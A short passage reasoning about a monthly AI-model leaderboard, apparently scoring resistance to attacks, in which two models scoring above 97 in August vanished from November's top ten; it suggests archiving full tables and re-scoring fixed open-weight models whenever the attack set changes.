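Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 both scored above 97 in August, but neither was in November's top ten, where the lowest score was 89.15. Each must have either lost more than eight points or been removed from the table. F5 could clarify such cases by archiving the full table each month, listing the models it removed, and scoring a few unchanged open-weight models with both the old and new tests whenever it changes the attacks.
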